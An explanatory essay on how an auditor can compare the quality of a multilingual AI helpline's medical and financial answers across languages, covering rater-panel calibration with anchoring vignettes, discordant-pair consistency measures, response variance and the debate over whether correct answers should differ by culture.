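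The doctors rated the English answers accurate, meaning a score above 5, in 123 of 168 ratings (73.3 percent), and the Spanish answers in 67 of 168 (39.9 percent). They also scored reliability, which covered the credibility of any sources, the evidence behind the answer and its clarity. By the same cut-off, 43 percent of English ratings and 25 percent of Spanish ones counted as reliable. The average accuracy score was 5.3 in English and 2.5 in Spanish on whether a patient can keep taking blood thinners during a colonoscopy, but 9.3 and 8.9 on treating acid reflux.

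There are reasons to doubt such a large gap for a language as well represented online as Spanish. The published figures are inconsistent. The median accuracy score in Spanish was 6, so at least half of the Spanish ratings should have been above 5, not 40 percent. There were also only 14 questions, and collecting twelve opinions about the same answer does little to show how ChatGPT would handle other questions. Several doctors said they found it hard to fit the survey around their clinical work, and Suvarnakar and colleagues warn that tiredness may have affected the scores.

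Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, used a similar design and found almost no gap. They asked 11 models 150 yes-or-no questions in English and Chinese, and two bilingual clinical experts marked the answers. The models were right 95.3 percent of the time in English and 93.8 percent in Chinese, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts also scored the answers out of 10 for completeness, precision and understandability. The only clear language difference in these scores was that DeepSeek's answers were harder to understand in English than in Chinese.

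The contrast between the two studies could come from their different languages, models or questions, or from the raters. Wu and colleagues point out that raters can't be blinded to the language of an answer. A doctor may expect less of a chatbot in Spanish and mark it generously, or find its Spanish stilted and mark it down. The gastroenterologists agreed with one another somewhat more about the Spanish answers than the English ones, but that doesn't rule out bias, because all twelve could share the same one.

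### When a 4 from one panel is not a 4 from another

The problem is worse when each language has its own panel. Suppose three doctors rate the helpline's English answers from 1 to 5, three others rate its Hindi answers, and both panels' scores average 4.0. The English panel may give a 4 only if an answer covers the drug interaction and the warning signs, while the Hindi panel gives a 4 to any answer without a mistake. In that case the Hindi answers are worse, even though the averages are the same.

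Survey researchers have known about this problem for decades. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), King, Murray and colleagues asked people in parts of China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office and nothing like that had happened in China.

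King and colleagues also asked respondents to rate five fictional characters on the same scale. One of them, Moses, lacks clean drinking water, cannot vote and thinks that nobody in the government cares. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When King and colleagues ranked each respondent's self-rating against that person's ratings of the characters, Mexico scored higher than China. Researchers call such descriptions *anchoring vignettes* because everyone rates the same fixed cases, so differences in those ratings reveal differences in standards.

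An auditor can't assume that two panels who never see each other's answers mean the same thing by a score of 4. Doctors' standards may vary less than survey respondents' because of their shared training, but the Japanese physicians still disagreed on about one verdict in four.

### Putting two panels on one scale

An auditor can check whether one panel is stricter than the other by having bilingual doctors rate some of the answers each panel rated, by having both panels rate the same sample answers, or by fitting a statistical model that estimates how strict each rater is. These invented figures for the helpline show how each method works.

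| Average score out of 5 | English panel | Hindi panel |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's answers | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The same answers, rated by bilingual doctors | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| A weak sample answer | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| A strong sample answer | 4.4 | 4.9 |

**Bilingual raters.** The auditor draws a random sample of answers that each panel has already rated, say 40 in each language, and two bilingual doctors rate all 80 in mixed order without seeing the panels' scores. They give the English answers 0.2 points less than the English panel did, and the Hindi answers 0.7 points less than the Hindi panel did, so the Hindi panel is half a point more lenient. On the bilingual doctors' scale, the assistant scores 3.8 in English and 3.3 in Hindi, even though the panels' raw averages were equal.

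All of this assumes that the bilingual doctors apply the same standard in both languages. If they mark Hindi half a point more strictly, that alone would account for a half-point gap in the scores. This could easily happen in India, where doctors trained in English may find a correct explanation in Hindi clumsy or vague. The auditor can test for it by giving the doctors a few answers in both languages, translated as closely as possible, and checking whether each pair gets the same mark. But if the Hindi version gets a lower mark, the cause may be a poor translation.

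The auditor adapts the vignettes of King and colleagues by having experts write sample answers of clearly different quality. A weak answer might say that ibuprofen relieves pain but not mention the blood-pressure tablets, while a strong one explains how the two interact, suggests an alternative and says when to get help. Translators put the same answers into each language, native experts check the translations, and the auditor mixes the samples, unmarked, with the assistant's real answers.

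The auditor then calculates how far the assistant's average lies from the weak sample's score to the strong sample's. For English this is (4.0 − 2.4) ÷ (4.4 − 2.4) = 0.8, or 80 percent of the way. For Hindi it is (4.0 − 2.9) ÷ (4.9 − 2.9) = 0.55. On the English panel's scale, the Hindi answers would score 2.4 + 0.55 × 2.0 = 3.5, half a point below the English ones.

The formula treats each step on the scale as equally large, which may be wrong. King and colleagues also give a version that uses only the order of the ratings. It records whether a rater placed an answer below the weak sample, level with it, between the two samples, level with the strong one or above it. They usually use five to seven vignettes rather than two, which allows finer distinctions.

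King and colleagues assume that people rate the vignettes by the same standard as the thing the researcher wants to measure, and that everyone sees a given vignette as showing the same level of quality. The first assumption should hold fairly well for chatbot answers, since a rater who can't tell the sample answers from the real ones has no reason to treat them differently. The evidence for the second is poor. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015) tested widely used health vignettes on 52,388 people in ten countries. The results were encouraging for the first assumption, but people in different countries and social groups often saw the same vignette as showing different levels of health. They give the hypothetical example of a character who visits a doctor once a year, which people in a rich country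 may take for a routine check-up and people in a poor country for a sign of illness.

*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, a study of older adults in eight African and Asian countries, reports that both assumptions failed between countries. Within India, however, people understood the vignettes in the same way. This is mildly encouraging for the helpline, whose callers all live there, but the vignettes described mobility and mental function, not the quality of medical advice in two languages.

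Suppose a sample answer tells the patient to see a doctor before taking the painkiller. The English panel, thinking of callers in Delhi, gives it a 4. The Hindi panel, thinking of callers who live hours from a clinic, gives it a 3. The formula would raise all the Hindi panel's scores to correct for strictness, even though the advice really is less useful to those callers. So it is safer to use sample answers as a warning than as a correction. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* uses them this way in nine European countries, to find the places where people read a scale differently from everyone else. If the helpline's two panels disagree widely about the samples, the auditor should ask them why before comparing any averages.

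**A severity term for each rater.** Here the auditor treats every score as the sum of separate parts:

score = quality of the answer − severity of the rater + random error

When two raters score the same answers, any consistent difference between their scores comes from their severity. With the bilingual doctors' severity set at zero, the English panel's is −0.2 and the Hindi panel's is −0.7. Adding these to the raw averages gives 3.8 and 3.3, the same as before. A model is better because it estimates severity for each doctor instead of each panel, uses every answer scored by at least two raters, and shows how uncertain the result is. Psychometricians often use a more elaborate version called a many-facet Rasch model.

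King and colleagues' own statistical model is more flexible than one that gives each person a single severity figure, because it lets people differ in where they draw the line between each pair of neighbouring categories. For example, people in countries with different life expectancies might start calling someone "elderly" at different ages. The model is therefore a better fit for a doctor who readily gives a 4 but almost never a 5.

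No model can work unless the panels overlap. If the English and Hindi doctors have no answers or raters in common, a Hindi average of 4.0 could come from an average panel rating good answers or a lenient panel rating mediocre ones, and collecting more ratings would not help. The simple model also assumes that a rater is equally severe from the first answer to the last, on every topic and in every language. That may not be true of a doctor who gets tired, or of one who is strict about doses and relaxed about everything else. And if only bilingual doctors connect the panels, any shift in their standard between Hindi and English becomes part of the estimated gap. Such a shift would not affect a comparison based on sample answers, so that method is worth using as well. If both methods put the difference at half a point, as they do here, the auditor has much better reason to believe it.

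### What limits the panels

The first limit is money. If the helpline's auditor asks 300 questions in each of English, Hindi and Hinglish, and three doctors rate each answer, the 2,700 ratings would take 225 hours at five minutes each. That doesn't include rating sample answers or the work of bilingual doctors. By comparison, Hamna and colleagues paid their lay raters 20 rupees per evaluation. An auditor on a small budget could use doctors only for questions where a wrong answer might injure someone.

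Scores from panels this small also depend heavily on which doctors join them. Suppose that individual doctors' average marks typically differ from the norm by half a point. Two panels of three rating equally good answers would then typically end up about 0.4 points apart by chance. Having the same doctors rate more answers does not fix this. The auditor needs more doctors, or enough overlap between panels to show how strict these doctors are. More doctors may be hard to find for many languages. The Georgia Tech team searched widely and had one expert for Hindi.

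Another problem with bilingual raters is that they are unlike most of the people who need the advice. The two experts who found DeepSeek's English harder to understand had done their medical training in Chinese, and native English speakers might have disagreed. A doctor who knows both languages will follow a Hindi answer full of English medical terms that a caller who reads only Hindi would not understand. Even the people who wrote Hamna and colleagues' questions were all aged 19 to 36, used chatbots regularly and, with one exception, had been to university. Doctors can judge whether the advice about the painkiller is right, but to find out whether it is clear, the auditor would do better to show it to Hindi-speaking callers and ask them to explain in their own words what they would now do.

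## Comparing a system's answers with one another across languages

An auditor who can get only a few days of a bilingual doctor's time can compare the assistant's answers across languages to decide which ones the doctor should review. The auditor asks the same question in English and in Hindi and checks whether the replies give the same advice. If the assistant warns English-speaking callers against taking ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets but tells Hindi-speaking callers that it is safe, the auditor can tell that one group is getting bad advice, and the doctor can then determine which.

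Nobody has to write a reference answer, so the auditor can test any question that makes sense in both languages, including the fixed-deposit question and thousands of real callers' messages, with their mistakes and family details. The auditor can also rerun the test cheaply every time the operator changes the model. Any experts involved can concentrate on the *discordant pairs*, the questions whose answers differ in substance between the two languages.

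The questions still have to be translated, and bad translations will cause some of the discordant pairs. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in Southeast Asian languages, inspected 16 tasks that had ended differently in English and in translation, looking for translations that could change whether an agent completed the task.

### Counting the answers that match

The simplest measure of cross-language consistency is a proportion:

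consistency = questions with the same answer in both languages ÷ all questions

In *MUBENCH*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to multiple-choice tests they had translated into 61 languages. In one test, a model reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. These are the results for four models.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Answers matching the English answer (%) |
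|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 33 | 93 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84 | 88 |

The two small Gemma models scored barely above the 33 percent or so expected from guessing among three options. Gemma-3-1B was nevertheless the most consistent model in the table, probably because it chose the same option almost every time, whatever the question or language. The other small Gemma model was the least consistent.

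Han and colleagues also divide consistency by the average accuracy in the two languages, to see which languages are consistent with each other after accounting for accuracy. This adjustment would not reveal Gemma-3-1B's weakness, because the model would score about 2.8, compared with 1.0 for Qwen2.5-72B.

A better safeguard is to subtract the agreement that would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for comparing two raters, does this:

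kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the assistant answers "safe" to 90 percent of questions about combining medicines, in both English and Hindi. Even if its answers in the two languages were unrelated, they would match 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually match 88 percent of the time, kappa is only 0.33. The auditor can calculate kappa without knowing which combinations are safe.

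Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, use a newer version called κp (kappa-p), which changes the chance term. It asks how often two systems with these accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated:

chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) ÷ (C − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies in the two languages and C is the number of options. The first product covers questions that both get right. The rest covers questions on which both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. (The full version uses the probability that the model gives each option, not only its final choice.)

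For example, a model might answer six three-option questions in two languages, getting the same five right in both and choosing different wrong options on the sixth. Its answers match 83 percent of the time, and Cohen's kappa is 0.71. Under the new definition, chance agreement is also 0.71, which makes κp 0.43. κp is lower than Cohen's kappa because it accounts for how often two accurate sets of answers would be expected to agree. (Mishra and colleagues print 0.45 for this example because they leave out the chance of choosing the same wrong option in both languages.)

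κp is good at showing whether a model makes the same mistakes in both languages. But calculating it requires the model's accuracy in each language, and therefore an answer key. It also works only for multiple-choice questions. The helpline's auditor could not use it for the fixed deposit.

### Taking long answers apart

Two 300-word replies can agree on the main point and differ on everything else, so Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared replies part by part in *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* They put 426 questions about diseases to four models in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. GPT-4o then split each reply into five parts, compared each part with the same part of the English reply, and labelled it consistent, partially consistent, contradictory or irrelevant. A missing part counted as irrelevant.

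GPT-4o and the human annotators often disagreed about the kind of inconsistency, so the team merged the last three labels into one. The table gives the percentage of replies from ChatGPT-4o, one of the four models, that were inconsistent with the English reply on each part.

| Part of the reply | Chinese | Turkish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer to the question | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Health benefits and outcomes | 36 | 44 | 33 |
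| Guidelines and evidence | 48 | 53 | 41 |
| Individual circumstances and caveats | 66 | 66 | 64 |
| Public-health advice and seeing a professional | 45 | 55 | 50 |

The open model Llama 3 did worse, with inconsistent direct answers in 31 percent of Chinese and Turkish replies and 26 percent of German ones. All four models are now old, but the pattern still matters for test design. An auditor who compared only the direct answers would have found ChatGPT-4o fairly consistent and missed the caveats, which differed about two times in three. A caveat can be the most important part of a reply, as the one about blood-pressure tablets is for the woman with the painkiller.

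The merged label covers differences that vary widely in importance. In one case, the English reply defined moderate coffee drinking as three to four cups a day, and the Chinese reply as one to two. In another, the English reply said that glacier milk powder was not a proven hangover remedy, while the Turkish reply said that it can relieve the symptoms. In a third, the German reply only left out the details of a curcumin study that the English reply cited.

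Most differences may be of a milder kind, where one answer is less complete than the other. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) compared answers to the same question under two language conditions and counted each kind of change separately. Where an answer got worse, the most common change was from correct to partial or incomplete (246 pairs). Another 102 gained an unsupported statement, and only 25 became contradictions. An automated judge assigned these labels, and human raters often disagreed with it, so the counts are rough.

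Schlicht and colleagues did not check whether any of the replies were true, so a Turkish caveat that differs from the English one could be better.

### The same decision in different words

An operator may not mind if an assistant is chattier in Hindi, as long as it gives callers the same advice as in other languages. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, sets out to test for this kind of consistency in a digital receptionist, which answers visitors in Mandarin, Cantonese and English in the lobby of an international financial institution. The receptionist may vary its style between languages, but it should take the same position on sensitive matters, promise the same services and stay within the same limits.

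Meng wrote a neutral, a mild and an emotionally charged question on each of nine topics, and asked all 27 in English, Mandarin and Cantonese. An automated judge scored each answer out of 24. The average score was 23.15, but scores differed between languages on 14 of the 27 questions, and by at least 3 points on five of them. The largest gap was 9 points, on a charged question where the answers scored 24 in English, 23 in Mandarin and 15 in Cantonese. No language was always the weakest, and on another charged question Cantonese scored 24 and English 19.

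Meng's measurement is weaker than the idea behind it. Different scores do not show that the decisions differed, and two answers with the same score could promise a visitor different things. The judge was given only one answer at a time, so it gave all 81 answers full marks for consistency between languages. It also labelled the Cantonese answer that scored 15 "excellent". Nobody reviewed the answers by hand, and Meng ran each question only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Most topics were politically sensitive, such as governance and media coverage, so the results are weak evidence about financial advice.

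The auditor can compare decisions directly by sorting the replies into a short list of actions. For the painkiller, these might be "take it", "don't take it" and "ask a doctor first". Won and Hu (2026) did something similar in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*. They gave eight models 600 questions, in 13 languages, about problems with friends, family, partners and colleagues, and asked them to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation.

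Won and Hu also tested the shortcut of asking in English and telling the model to answer as a native speaker of the other language. The models then recommended confrontation more often, and the less direct approach less often, than when they worked in that language. The helpline's auditor therefore has to ask in Hindi to find out what advice Hindi callers get.

### What agreement can prove

If the same answer is right in both languages, and the auditor has correctly identified which replies match, then any two matching replies are both right or both wrong. The accuracy gap between the languages therefore can't be larger than the share of questions whose replies don't match, even if the auditor doesn't know which replies are right.

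Every question belongs to one of four groups: both replies are right, only the English one is, only the Hindi one is, or neither is. So

English accuracy = (both right + only English right) ÷ all questions

Hindi accuracy = (both right + only Hindi right) ÷ all questions

Subtracting one from the other removes the questions that both got right:

gap = (only English right − only Hindi right) ÷ all questions

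If a system answers a question correctly in only one of two languages, its replies must differ, which makes them a discordant pair. The gap in accuracy between the two languages therefore cannot be larger than the share of discordant pairs, and experts need to judge only those pairs to find its exact size.

Suppose the auditor asks the assistant 500 questions in both English and Hindi, and the two replies disagree on 60 of them. The accuracy gap between the languages cannot exceed 60 ÷ 500, or 12 percentage points, in either direction. Bilingual doctors then read the 60 pairs.

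| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Replies match (not judged) | 440 |
| Only the English reply is right | 34 |
| Only the Hindi reply is right | 11 |
| Neither reply is right | 15 |

English is ahead by 34 − 11 = 23 questions, so the gap is 23 ÷ 500, or 4.6 percentage points. The doctors had to judge 120 replies instead of 1,000. If three doctors each spend five minutes on every reply, that takes 30 hours of their combined time instead of 250.

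Sometimes the auditor needs no doctors at all. If the operator counts scores within 3 points of each other as equal, then 15 or fewer discordant pairs would be enough to show equal accuracy on these 500 questions. (Whether the result holds for the questions that callers will ask next month is a statistical matter.)

The ceiling is often much higher than the real gap, because replies that are wrong in different ways raise the ceiling without adding to the gap. On *FirmCORe* (2026), a test of reasoning about business partnerships in Chinese and English, the model Gemma3-12B gave two different wrong answers to 43.3 percent of the questions.

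That cannot happen when only two answers are possible, since one of them must be right. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) examined Jev, a model that accepts or rejects other models' answers. In low-resource languages, 10.5 percent of its verdicts were wrong where the English verdict had been right, and 1.4 percent were right where the English verdict had been wrong. The discordant share was therefore 11.9 percent, almost the same as in the helpline example, but the accuracy gap was 9.1 points, about twice as large. A consistency score alone would not reveal that difference.

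*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cancellation to compare two classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Across 3,200 pairs, the two classifiers gave different answers on an average of about 55 items in every 500, so the saving in the helpline example is realistic.

They also show that the shortcut fails for some other measures. One is F1, a common score that combines how many real cases a system catches with how many of its alarms are real. Imagine that the assistant must spot which of ten callers need urgent care, and that four of them do. It gives the same verdict in both languages on seven callers, three "urgent" and four "not urgent". It calls the other three urgent in English but not in Hindi, and only one of them is. Hindi is then more accurate by one caller in ten, whatever the truth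 about the other seven. F1 depends on those seven:

| Where the other three urgent callers are | F1 in English | F1 in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Among those the assistant called "not urgent" in both languages | 0.20 | 0 |
| Among those it called "urgent" in both languages | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The same goes for how many times as likely a Hindi caller is to get a wrong answer as an English caller. In the helpline example, the same discordant pairs could come from error rates of 5.2 percent in English and 9.8 percent in Hindi, which is nearly double, or from rates of 40 and 44.6 percent, which is about 1.1 times as high.

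### Checking the answers that match

An assistant can be perfectly consistent across languages and still give bad advice in all of them. On *FirmCORe*, Gemma3-12B gave the same wrong answer in Chinese and English to 38.8 percent of the questions. For three newer Qwen models, the figure was between 21.5 and 26.2 percent.

A model's mistakes seem to carry over from one language to another. Mishra and colleagues tested eight models on 13,844 exam questions in each of 20 languages. As measured by κp, one model's answers in two languages were usually more alike than two models' answers in the same language. If an assistant says in both English and Hindi that a drug is safe, the second answer is therefore only weak confirmation of the first.

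The remedy is to have experts judge a random sample of the matching pairs too. If the doctors read 100 of the 440 and found that both replies were wrong in 10, that would suggest about 44 such pairs in total.

| | English accuracy (%) | Hindi accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all matching replies were right | 94.8 | 90.2 | 4.6 |
| If a tenth of them are wrong | 86.0 | 81.4 | 4.6 |

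The gap stays the same, but both languages go from passing to failing if the floor is 90. Even counting the sample, the doctors judge 320 replies instead of 1,000.

Medical researchers have faced a related problem when evaluating diagnostic tests. When they had no perfect test to compare a new one with, some rechecked only the patients on whom the new and old tests disagreed, using a third test that was also imperfect. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against this because it biases estimates of the new test's accuracy.

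The choice of the third test also matters. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* reviews studies of a stomach-bug test that detects germs' genetic material. Some of those studies used another genetic test to settle disagreements with older methods, and the reviewers expected it to agree with the new test. It generally did when only the new test had found a germ, but when only the older methods had found one, it agreed with them more often than with the new test.

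For the helpline, a doctor trained in English or an automated judge might favour the English reply. The auditor can reduce this risk by showing the doctors both replies in one language, without saying which is the translation, and then repeating some of the pairs in the other language.

Matching pairs can also differ in clarity. Two replies may give the same correct advice, one in plain English and the other in Hindi so stiff that the caller gives up halfway. The auditor would count them as a match, so the 4.6-point gap measures only accuracy.

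### How much the answers vary anyway

Some of the 60 discordant pairs would probably have been discordant even if the auditor had asked twice in English, because chatbots usually generate text partly at random.

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, suggest that random variation between answers explains much of the difference between languages. They asked five leading models each factual question ten times in each language. One question was when Kreeda Bharti, an organisation Wikipedia covers only in Hindi, was founded. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably gave the right year, 1992, in Hindi. In other languages its answers were scattered over many years but centred roughly on 1992. When the researchers pooled the ten answers, the differences between languages largely disappeared on about 90 percent of the questions in one test and 95 percent in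 another.

This result is useful to engineers because it suggests that the model often has the knowledge but gives it less consistently in some languages. It does little for callers, who ask once and act on the answer they get. If the assistant's answers vary more in Hindi, Hindi callers will get more wrong ones. The auditor should therefore score single replies, as callers receive them, rather than the majority answer of ten. The result also may not hold for advice or for low-resource languages, because the questions were factual and in languages with plenty of training text.

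To see how much of the disagreement comes from language, the auditor asks every question twice in each language and calculates

excess disagreement = disagreement between languages − average disagreement within a language

Suppose 5 percent of the English replies and 9 percent of the Hindi replies change in substance on a second run, while 12 percent of the English-Hindi pairs differ in substance. The average rate within a language is 7 percent, so the rate between languages is 5 percentage points higher.

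Using the average of the two makes the excess zero if the assistant is equally likely to give each answer in both languages, and positive otherwise. If the assistant gives answer k to a question with probability pₖ in English and qₖ in Hindi, the excess for that question is ½ Σ(pₖ − qₖ)². In a real test, the excess can come out slightly negative by chance.

A small excess does not invalidate the accuracy gap. Random variation leads the system to answer some questions correctly only in English and others only in Hindi, and these would balance out on average if it were equally accurate in both languages. This variation raises the 12-point ceiling and makes the 4.6-point estimate less precise, but it does not bias the estimate towards either language.

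It is better for the auditor to test the assistant at the randomness setting that callers get, because switching randomness off can change the answers as well as make them more consistent. With the setting at zero, Gemini dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986 every time, but at the normal setting its answers averaged 1991.7.

*When Languages Disagree* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers, and counted a case as solved if any one of several verdicts was right. Asking in more languages kept solving more cases, while asking again in the same language soon stopped helping. The paper takes this as a sign that the languages contribute different information. Its findings may be compatible with those of Piratla and colleagues despite the apparent contradiction, because if answers are more scattered in some languages, at least one answer is also more likely to be right by luck.

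Repeating a question works for financial advice too. In *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), models recommended how much of a household's savings to put in shares. Asking the same question twice changed their recommendations by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing only the household's stated risk tolerance changed them by 10.5 to 16.3 points on average. The helpline's auditor could run the same comparison, changing only the language.

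Even a few runs can show that a difference between languages is stable. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) ran 12 prompts three times in each of six languages on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a prompt contained an ambiguous reference, Claude declined to choose a meaning in all three German runs, but in Spanish it chose one without comment. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is not necessarily a fault. Baluta, an experienced language examiner, judged some of the stable differences to be appropriate.

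### When the matching is wrong

When there are thousands of pairs of replies, a language model usually judges whether each pair matches. Schlicht and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of native speakers on their team. Even after merging the labels into "consistent" and "inconsistent", they found agreement beyond chance of 0.71 for Chinese, 0.66 for Turkish and 0.50 for German, where 1 is perfect. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* used finer labels and found agreement of only 0.13 between human raters and each of two automated judges. The human raters also had trouble agreeing with one another, so part of the problem is that the categories are hard to apply.

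It helps to write down in advance what counts as a match. One workable rule is that two replies match if someone following either one would do the same thing and watch for the same dangers. Under that rule, two replies don't match if only one warns about blood-pressure tablets, but they can still match if only one cites a study.

The auditor should instruct the model to mark doubtful pairs as discordant. A doctor reads every pair marked discordant and can correct a wrong mark, which wastes only ten minutes. Doctors read only a sample of the pairs marked as matching, so they will miss a discordant pair wrongly marked as matching unless it is in that sample.

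The sample of matching pairs also gives an estimate of how many real differences were missed. If 3 of the 100 turn out to be discordant, there are probably about 13 among the 440. The ceiling on the gap then rises from 60 to 73 questions in 500, or 14.6 points. If all 13 favoured the same language, the true gap would be about 2.0 or 7.2 points, depending on which language it was. The doctors' marks on the three discordant pairs give some idea of which is more likely, but three pairs are weak evidence.

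The auditor can also check whether the matching step gives consistent verdicts. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) converted written advice for 952 people into figures, such as the share of savings to hold in stocks. It repeated the whole procedure five times, then kept the advice fixed and repeated only the conversion. Comparing the two sets of results separates variation in the advice from variation in the conversion. The helpline's auditor could run the matching step five times on the same replies and send the doctors every pair whose verdict changed between runs.

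The calculation still fails if the right answer depends on where the caller lives, because two matching replies could then be right for one caller and wrong for the other. Bui and colleagues give the example of osteoporosis, where American doctors estimate fracture risk with a tool that uses about ten variables, while the tool used in German-speaking countries uses about fifty more. The helpline's callers all live in India, so the auditor can state this in both versions of every question. An auditor comparing English answers for Americans with German answers for Austrians would have to remove such questions before counting the matches.

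## Whether the right answer should be the same in every language

Researchers disagree about how the assistant should answer the questions left out of the count. Bui and colleagues reviewed the work on medical questions and found two camps. One favors *consistency*, arguing that medical answers rest on scientific evidence, so any difference between languages is an error. The other favors *adaptation* because it believes a good answer depends partly on the patient's culture and health system, which makes some differences desirable.

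Most people who build multilingual medical tests assume in practice that the right answer is the same in every language. MedExpQA and CasiMedicos, for example, use translations of a Spanish licensing exam and keep the Spanish doctors' answers in each one. Bui and colleagues found that the builders of such tests usually cite the shortage of medical material in other languages and seldom argue that the answers are universal. A better argument for consistency is that nobody could defend some of the differences between models' answers as local custom. Bui and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Xu and Hu gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 mental-health tasks in English and Chinese. In Chinese, the models gave more stigmatising answers and underestimated how severe people's depression was.

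Supporters of adaptation can point to Myna Bolo, whose answers lost marks for leaving out American law and insurance. They can also cite workshops that Peters and colleagues held with citizens and health professionals in Latin America, which suggested that culture in healthcare is closely linked to money, distance and family. But people can also use "adaptation" to excuse bad medicine, and Bui and colleagues warn that their findings could be misused that way.

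### What professionals prefer

Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States: 170 medical professionals, 121 people in language technology and 57 anthropologists. Respondents read that AI systems sometimes answer the same medical question differently in different languages, then chose between two opinions. One was that language should not influence the answer, which should rest only on current scientific knowledge. The other was that language is part of cultural identity, which brings its own ideas of illness and healing, so the answer should follow the medical practices of the culture the question's language belongs to.

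Anthropologists favoured adaptation by at least three to one in every country. Among medical professionals, 65 percent chose consistency in Germany, 53 percent in Spain and 43 percent in the United States. The difference between Germany and the United States is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the six medical and language-technology groups, only the German medical group differed clearly from an even split, but some groups were too small to show a preference clearly. The Spanish language-technology group had 21 people, so even a split of 14 to 7 could easily be due to chance.

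Bui and colleagues also asked 11 open models to answer the survey as a member of each profession in each country, 20 times per combination. The table compares people's answers with those of models prompted in English.

| Profession | People choosing consistency (%) | Models in that role choosing consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropology | 19 | 16 |
| Medicine | 54 | 84 |
| Language technology | 61 | 80 |

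The models also got the differences between countries wrong. With English prompts, they chose consistency about 96 percent of the time when playing American medical professionals, compared with about 81 percent when playing German or Spanish ones. Among real professionals, Americans favored consistency least. A developer who used simulated doctors to decide how a chatbot should behave would get a misleading answer.

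The human results also have weaknesses. Bui and colleagues recruited through professional networks and the survey platform Prolific, and their "medical professionals" included 18 people with no qualification beyond high school. Nobody surveyed patients or anyone in a poorer country. Bui and colleagues expect more support for adaptation where traditional medicine plays a larger part in care, which is plausible but untested.

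The forced choice is a bigger problem. The most common theme, raised by 13 of the 44 respondents who left a substantive comment, was that the medical content should stay the same while the explanation may change. Eight others objected that language and culture are different. A doctor who thinks a Spanish speaker in Chicago should get American screening advice had no good option, because the adaptation answer tied medical practice to the language of the question. The survey shows that professionals disagree, but it can't show how many think advice should fit where the patient lives.

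### The dispute applied to particular questions

People who want the same answer in every language and people who want answers adapted to local circumstances disagree less about specific questions. Neither side could defend an assistant that warns in English, but not in Hindi, about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. If the same reply suggests another painkiller, any brand it names should be one the user can buy. It is therefore better to classify each point in an answer as universal or local than to classify the whole question.

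Osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile, is harder to sort. Doctors in the United States and in German-speaking countries draw on the same international research and want to find patients whose fracture risk is high enough to treat. But their guidelines use different tools to estimate that risk, and the one in German-speaking countries is much more detailed. Bui and colleagues attribute such differences partly to social and economic conditions and to the preferences of the people who write guidelines. An assistant should explain what osteoporosis does to bones the same way everywhere. But when a woman in Vienna asks how her doctor will assess her risk, it should describe the Austrian procedure, even if she asks in English.

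The age at which cancer screening starts also varies. When *Cancer screening recommendations* compared high-income countries in 2018, only Austria and Japan advised people at average risk to begin bowel-cancer screening at 40. Some of those ages may have changed since. The tests differ too. According to *Global variability in colorectal cancer screening guidelines*, the American options range from a yearly stool test to a colonoscopy every ten years, and doctors decide case by case whether to screen people aged 76 to 85. A 78-year-old in Chicago should be told that whether to get screened depends on her health, whichever language she uses.

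*Dr. LLM Will See You Now* (Zeng, Steinke and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4.5 on bowel-cancer screening advice for several countries. When asked in English, the model gave advice that fully matched local guidelines or expert surgeons in 63 percent of 54 cases for Italy and 41 percent for Romania. Asking in Italian raised the Italian figure to 65 percent, and asking in Romanian left the Romanian figure at 41. An auditor who compared only the two languages for each country would have found almost no gap, although the advice was much worse for Romania than for Italy.

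Financial questions often have no universal answer because the rules vary. Deposit insurance guarantees savers their money back, up to a limit, if a bank fails, but the limit and the accounts covered depend on the bank's scheme. Pension tax depends on the countries involved, and a worker who has moved may face two countries' rules. The saver's language doesn't affect either, so supporters of consistency and supporters of adaptation should mark these answers the same way, provided they know which country's rules apply.

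### A language is not a country

Spanish speakers live in Madrid, rural Oaxaca and Chicago, so their language alone doesn't identify their health system or local guidelines. Bui and colleagues point out that researchers often use language as a stand-in for culture because every question has a language, while few people mention those other details. Models also seem to treat language as a stand-in for culture.

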